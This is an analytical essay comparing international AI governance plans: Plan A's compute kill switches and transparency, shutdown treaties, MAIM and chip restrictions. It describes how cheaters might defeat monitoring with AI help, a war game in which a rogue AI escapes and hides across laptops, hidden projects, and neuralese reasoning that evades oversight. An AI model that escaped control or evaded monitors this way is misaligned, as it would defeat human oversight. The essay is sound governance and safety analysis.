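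Kokotajlo isn't committed to Canada or Mongolia as hosts for the data centres, and thinks plenty of countries would volunteer. Mongolia has no AI industry, and in return for hosting the data centres it might get to inspect them or even own some of them. But a host could also destroy them, so the negotiators would have to agree on which countries to trust with that power. Kokotajlo finds it very plausible that they would fail. The people he has talked to disagree about which method is less realistic. Some say America would never put its data centres in Mongolia, and others say politicians would never trust a kill switch.

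The plan treats chips from before the deal differently. Countries put as much compute as they had before the deal into "cold storage", where their rivals can't destroy it. Davidson gives the shares.

| | Compute in 2040 | Compute in cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

If everyone destroyed everything except the stored chips, the United States would go from having less than twice China's compute to having ten times as much, the same ratio as before the deal. Little else would return to how it was. Everyone would still know the published algorithms, and after 2035 they would probably still have copies of Top-Expert-Dominating AI to run on the stored chips. The new race would therefore start much closer to superintelligence than the old one did.

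Destroying only the data centres wouldn't be enough, because a country with billions of robots could quickly build chip factories and fill new data centres. So Plan A also places the factories and robots in special economic zones that the rival can easily destroy. By the 2030s, these zones contain most of the physical economy.

### Noticing in time

Davidson sees three challenges for this arrangement. If inspectors took several days to notice a breach, the explosion might already be over. The cheating country might also have copied its best models and research to somewhere safe, so it would start the next race well ahead. Finally, it could use millions of expert-level AIs to try to defeat the monitoring. Davidson proposes that AIs everywhere should refuse to help with this, although he admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring have to study the same weaknesses.

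Kokotajlo's answer is total research transparency. A company audited once a month can do what it likes between visits. Under Plan A, logs from the research data centres would appear on a public website as the work happened, so rival companies could object at once. This is a good safeguard against a company that openly tests the limits, but a weaker one against a government that starts by tampering with the monitoring, as Davidson expects a serious cheater to do.

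Once a country has noticed a breach, it has to act before the cheater can defend its data centres. Davidson suggests forbidding countries to keep troops near their own data centres. But more than two countries will matter by then. If Europe reaches the frontier, some of its data centres will presumably be within America's reach and others within China's. America would have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach, and China and Europe could break the deal together. The rest of the world holds 45 per cent of the compute in 2040, more than either of the two countries the arrangement was designed around, so the problem of additional countries seems to me a bigger gap than Davidson's short discussion suggests.

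### Whether anyone would do it

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's compute might choose not to. Suppose the United States breaks the deal and China finds out. China can destroy the American data centres, knowing that America will then destroy China's, or it can join the race and keep everything it has built.

Nuclear deterrence works because America knows that Russia would strike back if attacked. Under Plan A, the same fear of retaliation would protect a country that cheated. If America broke the agreement, China would leave American data centres alone because it knows that America would strike back.

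The figures for cold storage make this worse for China. If it retaliated against American cheating, its compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. If China cheated, the United States would regain its old lead by retaliating, so it would have a motive to do so. The arrangement therefore seems to restrain China more than it restrains the United States, and Chinese negotiators presumably know this.

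Domestic politics would also get in the way. Presidents change, and the public may lose interest in a pause that lasts for years. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater, and even a few days of hesitation might be too long.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost of destroying compute would be huge, and says it should be. If it were cheap, countries would threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants them to consider it only when they fear something worse, such as a rival about to disempower them completely. He gives the example of a Chinese company working on a method that would let AIs learn on the job but also break many alignment techniques. If the Chinese regulator allowed it, the Americans might object, impose tariffs or threaten to leave China out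 of the next Olympics, but they would destroy the data centres only if they were terrified.

Kokotajlo also concedes that a country might go ahead with superintelligence, betting that the others won't act to stop it. In his example, the deal has gone well for several years, alignment researchers have made real progress, a new president is enthusiastic about AI, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies over it. So America goes ahead, and everyone else "just sort of hopes and prays". Kokotajlo considers even this a massive improvement on the present, because the world would have had years to study and criticise the safety arguments, and the other governments must have judged the risk tolerable, or they would have stepped in.

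I find the first half of that reply more convincing than the second. A government might hold back because it thinks the risk is small or because it can't bear the consequences of acting, and nobody could tell which from its inaction. His example is also an open breach that people have argued about for months. If the breach were secret, officials might have a few hours to decide whether to destroy their own country's prosperity based on an alarm.

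Davidson suggests a possible fix in which, as compute accumulates, governments program highly reliable AIs to bomb the data centres of any country that breaks the treaty, without human approval. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. Governments would also have to trust AIs with these strikes years before they trust them with nuclear launches, which happens around 2040 in the scenario.

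### What China would keep

Davidson's other big worry is that a failed deal would leave China stronger. China is now well behind in both compute and algorithms, and Plan A would nearly close the compute gap and completely close the algorithmic one. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would enter the race with 20 per cent of the world's compute, up from 8. If both sides did destroy their data centres, China would lose that gain but keep the algorithms and, most likely, the latest chip technology. Its industrial advantage over the United States would also matter when both countries had to rebuild.

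He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably end in a single global dictator. Still, he believes Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this one, and is sympathetic to the plan overall. He would like a version that does more to preserve the current balance, and leans towards one that limits chips and lets software advance slowly. Kokotajlo called that a very reasonable alternative.

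Kokotajlo thinks China is probably getting the algorithms anyway, but that argument doesn't apply to the chip technology, or to the compute if nobody destroys it.

### An older idea with a similar name

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed something similar more than a year before *Plan A* appeared. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. States that expect sabotage have less reason to make such a bid.

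MAIM needs no treaty, because it relies on AI projects already being fairly easy to sabotage. Under Plan A, countries agree to make their projects easier to sabotage, and the plan is meant to keep the damage from starting a war. MAIM also lets a country attack a single project, whereas a country that carries out Plan A's threat should expect to lose its own data centres. Davidson's argument about willingness therefore applies less directly to MAIM, although a state that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival still has to fear other kinds of retaliation.

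*Plan A* has a section on its own version of the idea, and soon after the launch Hendrycks complained in the comments that it didn't mention MAIM. He wrote that he had told the project about the omission before publication, that the authors had cited other related work, and that in any other context the omission would be plagiarism. He called it "a bewildering unforced error" and asked them to fix it. In a review on his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz also described *Plan A*'s compute destruction as "a version of MAIM". The two proposals differ enough that the authors could have reached theirs independently, but the resemblance is obvious and a citation would have been easy to add.

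### Hidden projects

A country could also cheat without using its declared data centres. The authors imagined the Chinese Communist Party building a secret project under a hydroelectric power station, and calculated how much power it would need, how it would get smuggled chips and how fast its research would go. They gave it about 500,000 H100-equivalents and estimated that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader worked out from the scenario that the project's AI would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044.

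The rule behind Davidson's arithmetic offers a rough check. The hidden project has about 200 times less compute than AI research in the rest of the world. Under the rule, its research would go about 40 times slower, so a year's work would take 40 years. If a single company with a quarter of the world's research compute could have done that work in a year, the project has 50 times less compute than the company and would need about 15 years. Leaked algorithms would shorten both times. If the rule is roughly correct, more than a decade seems about right.

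Some people disagree and think a small team could do it in two years. Kokotajlo replies that the big companies, with all their compute, could then do it in a few months, so anyone who fears hidden projects should fear the present race even more. This is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't show that Plan A is the right one, because a ten-year deal is not much use against a hidden project that needs only two years.

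AI 2040: Plan A's confidence about hidden projects and Davidson's "dry tinder" worry, that AI progress could be explosive after a collapse, both depend on compute mattering a great deal. If compute matters less than they assume, progress after a collapse would be less explosive, but half a million hidden chips would be more dangerous. The two problems are therefore unlikely to be at their worst together.

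A breakthrough could make the estimate wrong. In a LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's review, a reader asked whether a hidden project might develop a brain-like design and scale it up to superintelligence. Another commenter replied that sudden architectural improvements that work with far less compute than frontier systems use seem rare. But one would be enough, and Plan A would have the whole world publishing its research for a decade.

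A rogue AI might also do hidden research of its own, and threatening to destroy data centres would not deter it. About four of the project's 100 or so war games ended with a rogue AI moving between collections of laptops while the police hunted for it. Its escape had frightened governments into a deal rather like Plan A, and one or both of the great powers were running small secret projects on smuggled chips. The rogue AI was the smartest mind on the planet, but it had hardly any compute for research and had to persuade people to shelter it. The players ran out of time, so nobody knows who would have won.

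### If alignment is still unsolved in 2040

Kokotajlo's number one concern is that regulators approve something dangerous even though nobody has cheated. Destroying compute would not help in that case, because no government would believe there was anything to punish. He says Plan A reduces this risk as far as it can by giving regulators more time and information and by letting outside scientists and rival companies argue with them. He adds that anyone who is really afraid of this mistake should prefer a complete shutdown.

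The temptation to build superintelligence would be strongest if 2040 arrived and researchers still couldn't align it. Plan A allows the pause to continue for as long as necessary. But after a decade of waiting, the regulators would have to tell the public that the work wasn't finished and that they didn't know when it would be, while some company would surely claim to have solved alignment.

Waiting also makes a collapse more dangerous if countries keep building data centres. At the middle of the project's growth range for the late 2030s, each extra year would make a later explosion nearly 40 per cent faster. Ten more years would cut Davidson's 14 hours to about half an hour. The formula is plainly meaningless at that extreme, but the trend is towards a faster explosion. The Consortium could stop adding data centres during an extension, though this would slow economic growth.

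A hidden project would also be catching up during a pause. Kokotajlo's usual remedy is for the Consortium to let the open projects go just fast enough to stay ahead, allowing for the hidden one probably stealing much of their progress. The Consortium can't do that while the open projects are paused. When a reader raised the danger of losing the lead, one of the authors replied that by 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no hidden project exists. Extending the pause would depend heavily on governments being right about that.

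Alexander also considers the dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The longer the world waits, the more these dangers count against waiting, and he favours a delay of decades but not centuries. He is willing to wait until 2100 only once aligned AIs have the final say over nuclear weapons. If researchers can't align even human-level AIs by 2040, governments will have to maintain the agreement by themselves.

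## Shutting down or restricting chips instead

Under Plan A, a long pause is dangerous partly because countries keep building data centres while they wait. Governments could avoid this by stopping AI progress, or by allowing only the progress that researchers can make with a limited number of chips. The authors take both ideas seriously. Larsen's list of plans that might compete with Plan A includes an indefinite halt (Plan S) and arms-control treaties limiting how many AI chips a country may own or acquire. It also includes a "CERN for AI", a single international project that would develop frontier AI while regulators kept all other projects well behind.

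### What Plan S would stop

Under Plan S, countries stop developing frontier AI for at least a few years. People can keep using existing models, but governments ban training better ones and researching better algorithms. In the authors' short story about the plan, such research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. The authors expect AI progress to slow at least tenfold.

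For the first few months, Plans A and S look almost the same. Both halt training but allow inference, so they need the same kind of inspection. They diverge in 2030, when Plan A's Consortium lets research resume. A president could therefore sign a deal first and choose between the plans later. That choice couldn't wait very long, because countries that have built enormous new data centres will be reluctant to give them up.

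Versions of Plan S differ in what would end the halt. Larsen mentions progress on alignment, lie detectors, human uploads (working copies of people's minds on computers) and ways to make people more intelligent.

A much more detailed version already exists as a legal text. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, as in Plan A. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, about a twentieth of what was used to train GPT-4. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $640,000 at $40,000 each) would have to let inspectors monitor it. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence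 closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The researchers think it would work if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist and further advances in AI could make it inadequate.

The draft treaty differs from Plan A mainly in how the restrictions end. Plan A has a rough schedule for making AIs more capable and using them for alignment work. Under the treaty, an international body would relax the rules once that is safe. Some supporters of Plan A say the treaty therefore lacks an exit plan. Supporters of a shutdown reply that a detailed schedule written today would be guesswork, because people will know much more about how to resume when the time comes.

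The dispute is partly about names, since an international body that started approving more capable AIs one at a time would be running something very like Plan A. The authors suspect that Plan A would follow a decade of Plan S. The substantive disagreement is over whether to make AIs more capable during that decade.

### The odds of a long deal

The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but don't recommend it. They think a shutdown deal would plausibly collapse within a decade and that researchers would make little progress on alignment in the meantime. The race would then resume, perhaps after a world war or with a large stock of chips ready to use. They grant that the race might also resume from a better position, and that Plan S is simpler than Plan A and harder to get wrong, though AI companies would fight it.

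Like a shutdown, Plan A's agreement could be unstable. Friedman reports that the authors put the chance of it collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. According to Mowshowitz's review on thezvi, Raymond Arnold, who works at Lightcone, thinks the choice among versions of Plans A and S depends heavily on how long a deal would hold. The next table extends the authors' figure to other periods by assuming the risk is the same every year, though the authors don't assume this.

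| How long the deal has to last | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 72% |
| 10 years | 52% |
| 25 years | 19% |
| 40 years | 7% |
| 100 years | about 0.1% |

The later rows are reliable only if that assumption holds. A taboo can grow stronger as people get used to it, but the fear that produced a treaty can also fade once the danger seems distant. The authors' figure is also for Plan A, and a shutdown could be more or less stable. Mowshowitz explains the authors' preference by saying that people will stop supporting the deal unless they see some progress and get some of the benefits. People would receive a dividend under Plan A but would mostly go without such benefits under Plan S.

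On the other hand, a country would have less to gain quickly by breaking Plan S than by breaking Plan A. A country that broke Plan A in the late 2030s would already have AIs as good as top human experts and a vast stock of chips to run them on, while one that broke Plan S would have to start from the models of 2029. The authors' first premise is therefore plausible for any ten-year deal, but it doesn't clearly favour Plan A.

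### Taking the chip industry apart

One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post proposed a way to make a collapse much less dangerous. The reader asked why governments with the political will for Plan A couldn't dismantle the industry that makes the chips. Under this proposal, China and America's allies would destroy many of their existing AI chips, the factories, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. They would also destroy the equipment for making those machines and disperse the engineers so that companies lost their expertise.

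The reader estimated that if the deal then failed, countries racing at full speed would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AIs again. Diplomats could use that time to revive the agreement. Governments would also find it much easier to look for new chip factories than to stop people from using dangerous algorithms. The reader doubted that governments could slow that use by more than a factor of two.

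This answers the authors' third premise better than anything in the standard version of Plan S. A deal that lasted only ten years would delay frontier AI by 20 to 30 years, because nobody could simply switch the data centres back on. One of the authors replied that the proposal was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden projects.

Under Plan A, a project with 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage because the legal projects would stay far ahead, but under Plan S the legal projects stand still. In the author's example, by 2040 the economy has recovered and governments are still arguing about how to restart AI. Meanwhile, a hidden project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. It would probably reach superintelligence a few years after that.

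A hundred thousand chips is a reasonable assumption, because Alexander's estimate in *Introducing Plan A* implies that about thirty times that many would be missing in 2029.

The reader still wasn't very afraid of hidden projects. Two governments scared enough to blow up their own chip-making machines would probably be too scared to build superintelligence in secret, and it wasn't clear who else could hide so many chips. Another commenter objected that each government would still gain power by slightly exceeding the treaty's limit. More fear would make them agree on a lower limit, with the same reason to cheat. The reader's only answer was that countries sometimes keep their promises when it doesn't suit them.

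The reader also put the chance of spies finding such a project at over 70 per cent, after which other countries would bomb it. That alone is not very reassuring, since a 30 per cent chance of missing a project that could decide the future is large. The physical arguments are better. The reader understood that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and a hidden project couldn't replace them if nobody was making any. Even if the project succeeded, its AI would find few robots and data centres to take over, so the AI would have to build an industrial base that other countries could see. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could try to seize part of a huge existing robot economy.

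The author didn't think the outcome was obvious. It depends a lot on whether a project could stockpile enough chips to outlast the halt, and whether better algorithms would let it manage with the few chips that still worked.

Investors would hate the proposal. The reader first guessed that it would cost them no more than about twice what Plan A would. Another commenter pointed out that postponing explosive growth by a century is much worse for investors than postponing it by a decade, especially as Plan A allows rapid growth in between. The reader conceded this and estimated that dismantling the industry would cause a stock market crash two to three times as big as the one at the start of Plan A. Both crashes would be enormous, and companies would lobby hard against either plan.

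Some supporters of a shutdown think that a government able to carry out all of Plan A would need only a few more steps to impose one. A shutdown might also be more popular with people who dislike AI, since Plan A would automate most of their jobs. Another reader of the launch post wanted to halt general AI as soon as possible, continue narrow work such as drug development, and let 2026-level AI spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years. This reader doubted that most people wanted the world Plan A would create, even if each person received a million dollars a year.

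### What to do with the time

The authors' second premise is that a halt would waste most of the extra time it provided. One of them told the reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry that this would do some good, but much less than Plan A if AIs didn't become more capable during the deal and people didn't use them heavily for useful work.

The reader answered that over the next hundred years the world might make as much progress towards democracy, stability and peace as Europe has made since 1926, and that restarting AI would be much safer if America and China got on as well as France and Germany do now. This is an odd example, because the Second World War began only 13 years into that century, so it supports the authors' fear that a shutdown could end in a war at least as well as it supports the reader's hope.

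Other readers would use the time to make people more intelligent, and so more likely to solve alignment. One said this was what humanity would do differently with more time, and compared building superintelligence now to an irreversible decision made while drunk. An author replied that more intelligent people might just build superintelligence faster, since many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent. The author also thought greatly raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years or so.

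A small group of exceptional researchers could appear only slightly sooner. A specialist in the thread thought changing embryos' genes would quite likely work within the next couple of decades, but enhancing adults looked a lot harder. Children born in the mid-2040s would be old enough to do research around 2070, about 40 years after the deal. If the risk of collapse stayed constant, a deal would have only a 7 per cent chance of lasting that long.

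The same author accepted that the world could become better prepared without any enhancement. People might develop open-source lie detectors and ways to monitor AI without invading privacy. The public might also reason better about the risks, and companies might have to prove that their AIs were safe, rather than critics having to prove that they weren't. None of this requires more capable AI, so the second premise is too strong if it means that a halt would achieve almost nothing. It is much more convincing as a claim about alignment experiments on advanced AIs, because researchers can't study systems that don't exist.

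### Soares's route to a shutdown

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks those experiments would probably mislead people. In a statement Mowshowitz quotes, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen to it after coming so far.

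Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Soares, explain in *The Problem* why MIRI is so pessimistic. They expect superintelligence to pursue its own goals and think its makers would very likely give it the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like their present understanding.

They also argue that AIs tend to pass through the human level quickly. In the board game Go, AIs had never won a match against even the weakest human professionals, and a year later they never lost one to the best. A similar jump would be a problem for Plan A, which needs AIs to stay near the level of top human experts for years while people use them for alignment research. But Go is a single game, and its AI developers wanted to win by as much as possible. The Consortium would be trying to stop at the human level, and could test its AIs between small increases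 in training. The example still shows that we shouldn't expect AI to stop at that level by itself.

Soares still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. If humanity is especially competent and lucky, it could notice the warning signs in time, so attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal" to him.

Although their recommendations differ, Soares expects regulators to approve something dangerous, which is the mistake Kokotajlo worries about most. Kokotajlo trusts open research to make that mistake less likely. But Soares thinks the researchers and their AIs will share the same false beliefs, so adding more of them would mostly increase confidence in those beliefs.

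The switch Soares hopes for would also get harder every year. By the time the evidence arrived, whole economies would depend on the data centres, and governments would have to abandon those data centres because of an argument among alignment researchers.

### Fewer chips and better software

Restricting chips would make that switch easier. In a critique for Forethought, Davidson suggests that governments avoid piling up "dry tinder" by reversing Plan A's approach. They would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and slowly make AI more capable by improving the software.

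Plan A relies on plentiful chips for a serious reason. A company with plenty of compute can build a very large model that reasons in text people can read, while a company that has to get the same ability from less compute may need a smaller model that reasons in neuralese, as Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*. Davidson accepts that this matters a great deal for alignment, but he answers that somebody will eventually have to align neuralese models unless the world bans them forever. Under Plan A, highly capable AIs with readable reasoning would do that work while the world had a dangerous number of chips. Under his alternative, less capable AIs with readable reasoning would help people do it, but everyone could slow down or stop more safely.

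Software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Davidson would improve security and favour algorithms that work well only with large amounts of compute. He would also have companies design their software and chips together, so that the software ran very inefficiently on anyone else's hardware. These measures would help, but a hidden project would still gain more from each theft than under Plan A, where better software contributes less of the progress.

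Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, so he argues for starting with the one that is easier to reverse. If governments restrict chips and then find that they can't trust neuralese models, they can build more data centres, though that takes time. If they build the data centres first and then find that they can't catch cheaters quickly enough, they have to destroy both the data centres and the factories. This is a good argument even for someone who slightly prefers Plan A. It is weaker if the first few software advances are the dangerous ones, because nobody can reverse those either.

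A Lightcone staff member proposed a similar plan, "Plan A*", on LessWrong. Governments would carry out much of Plan A but would heavily restrict the supply of chips instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress. They would expect algorithms to keep improving, but more slowly, because researchers need chips for experiments. The staff member thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds.

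Larsen's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. Stretching one year of fast progress to between 15 and 30 years would then take roughly 30 to 80 times less compute. This extrapolates his estimate well beyond a factor of ten, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a ban on new chips would not be enough at first, because existing chips would keep working for several years. Governments would also have to destroy many of them or keep them away from AI research.

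Larsen thinks a version of Plan A that relied on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. It would also make a sudden discovery less dangerous. A reader of the launch post pointed out that if governments suppress easy improvements to algorithms while building chips, someone who finds one of those improvements can use it on a huge stock of hardware.

Neither version would satisfy people who fear the discovery of how to build superhuman AI that runs on modest hardware. One reader who expected this wanted penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. Under this proposal, researchers would need security clearances, and American and Chinese officials would work permanently in each other's laboratories. One author was open to something like this if there were political will, but thought that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter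 pointed out that both governments would learn any secret algorithm and could then run it without telling each other. The first reader had no real solution, but hoped that the delay would give people time to think of one.

### Durability and difficulty

The choice among these plans depends on how long a deal would last and how hard alignment is. If AIs at the level of top experts can help people solve alignment within about ten years, Plan A makes the best use of a deal that may not last much longer. If a deal would hold for several decades, the main downsides of waiting would be slower growth and the loss of lives that better medicine might have saved. Someone who shares Soares's view of alignment would then have little reason to build more capable AIs early.

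The choice is hardest if alignment takes decades and deals tend to fail within ten years. Plan A would probably give people false confidence, and an ordinary shutdown would probably end before they knew enough about alignment. How much time remains after the deal fails would then matter more than how well the plan works while the deal holds. A world with few chips and no chip factories would have years to negotiate again, while one that had followed Plan A might have only days.
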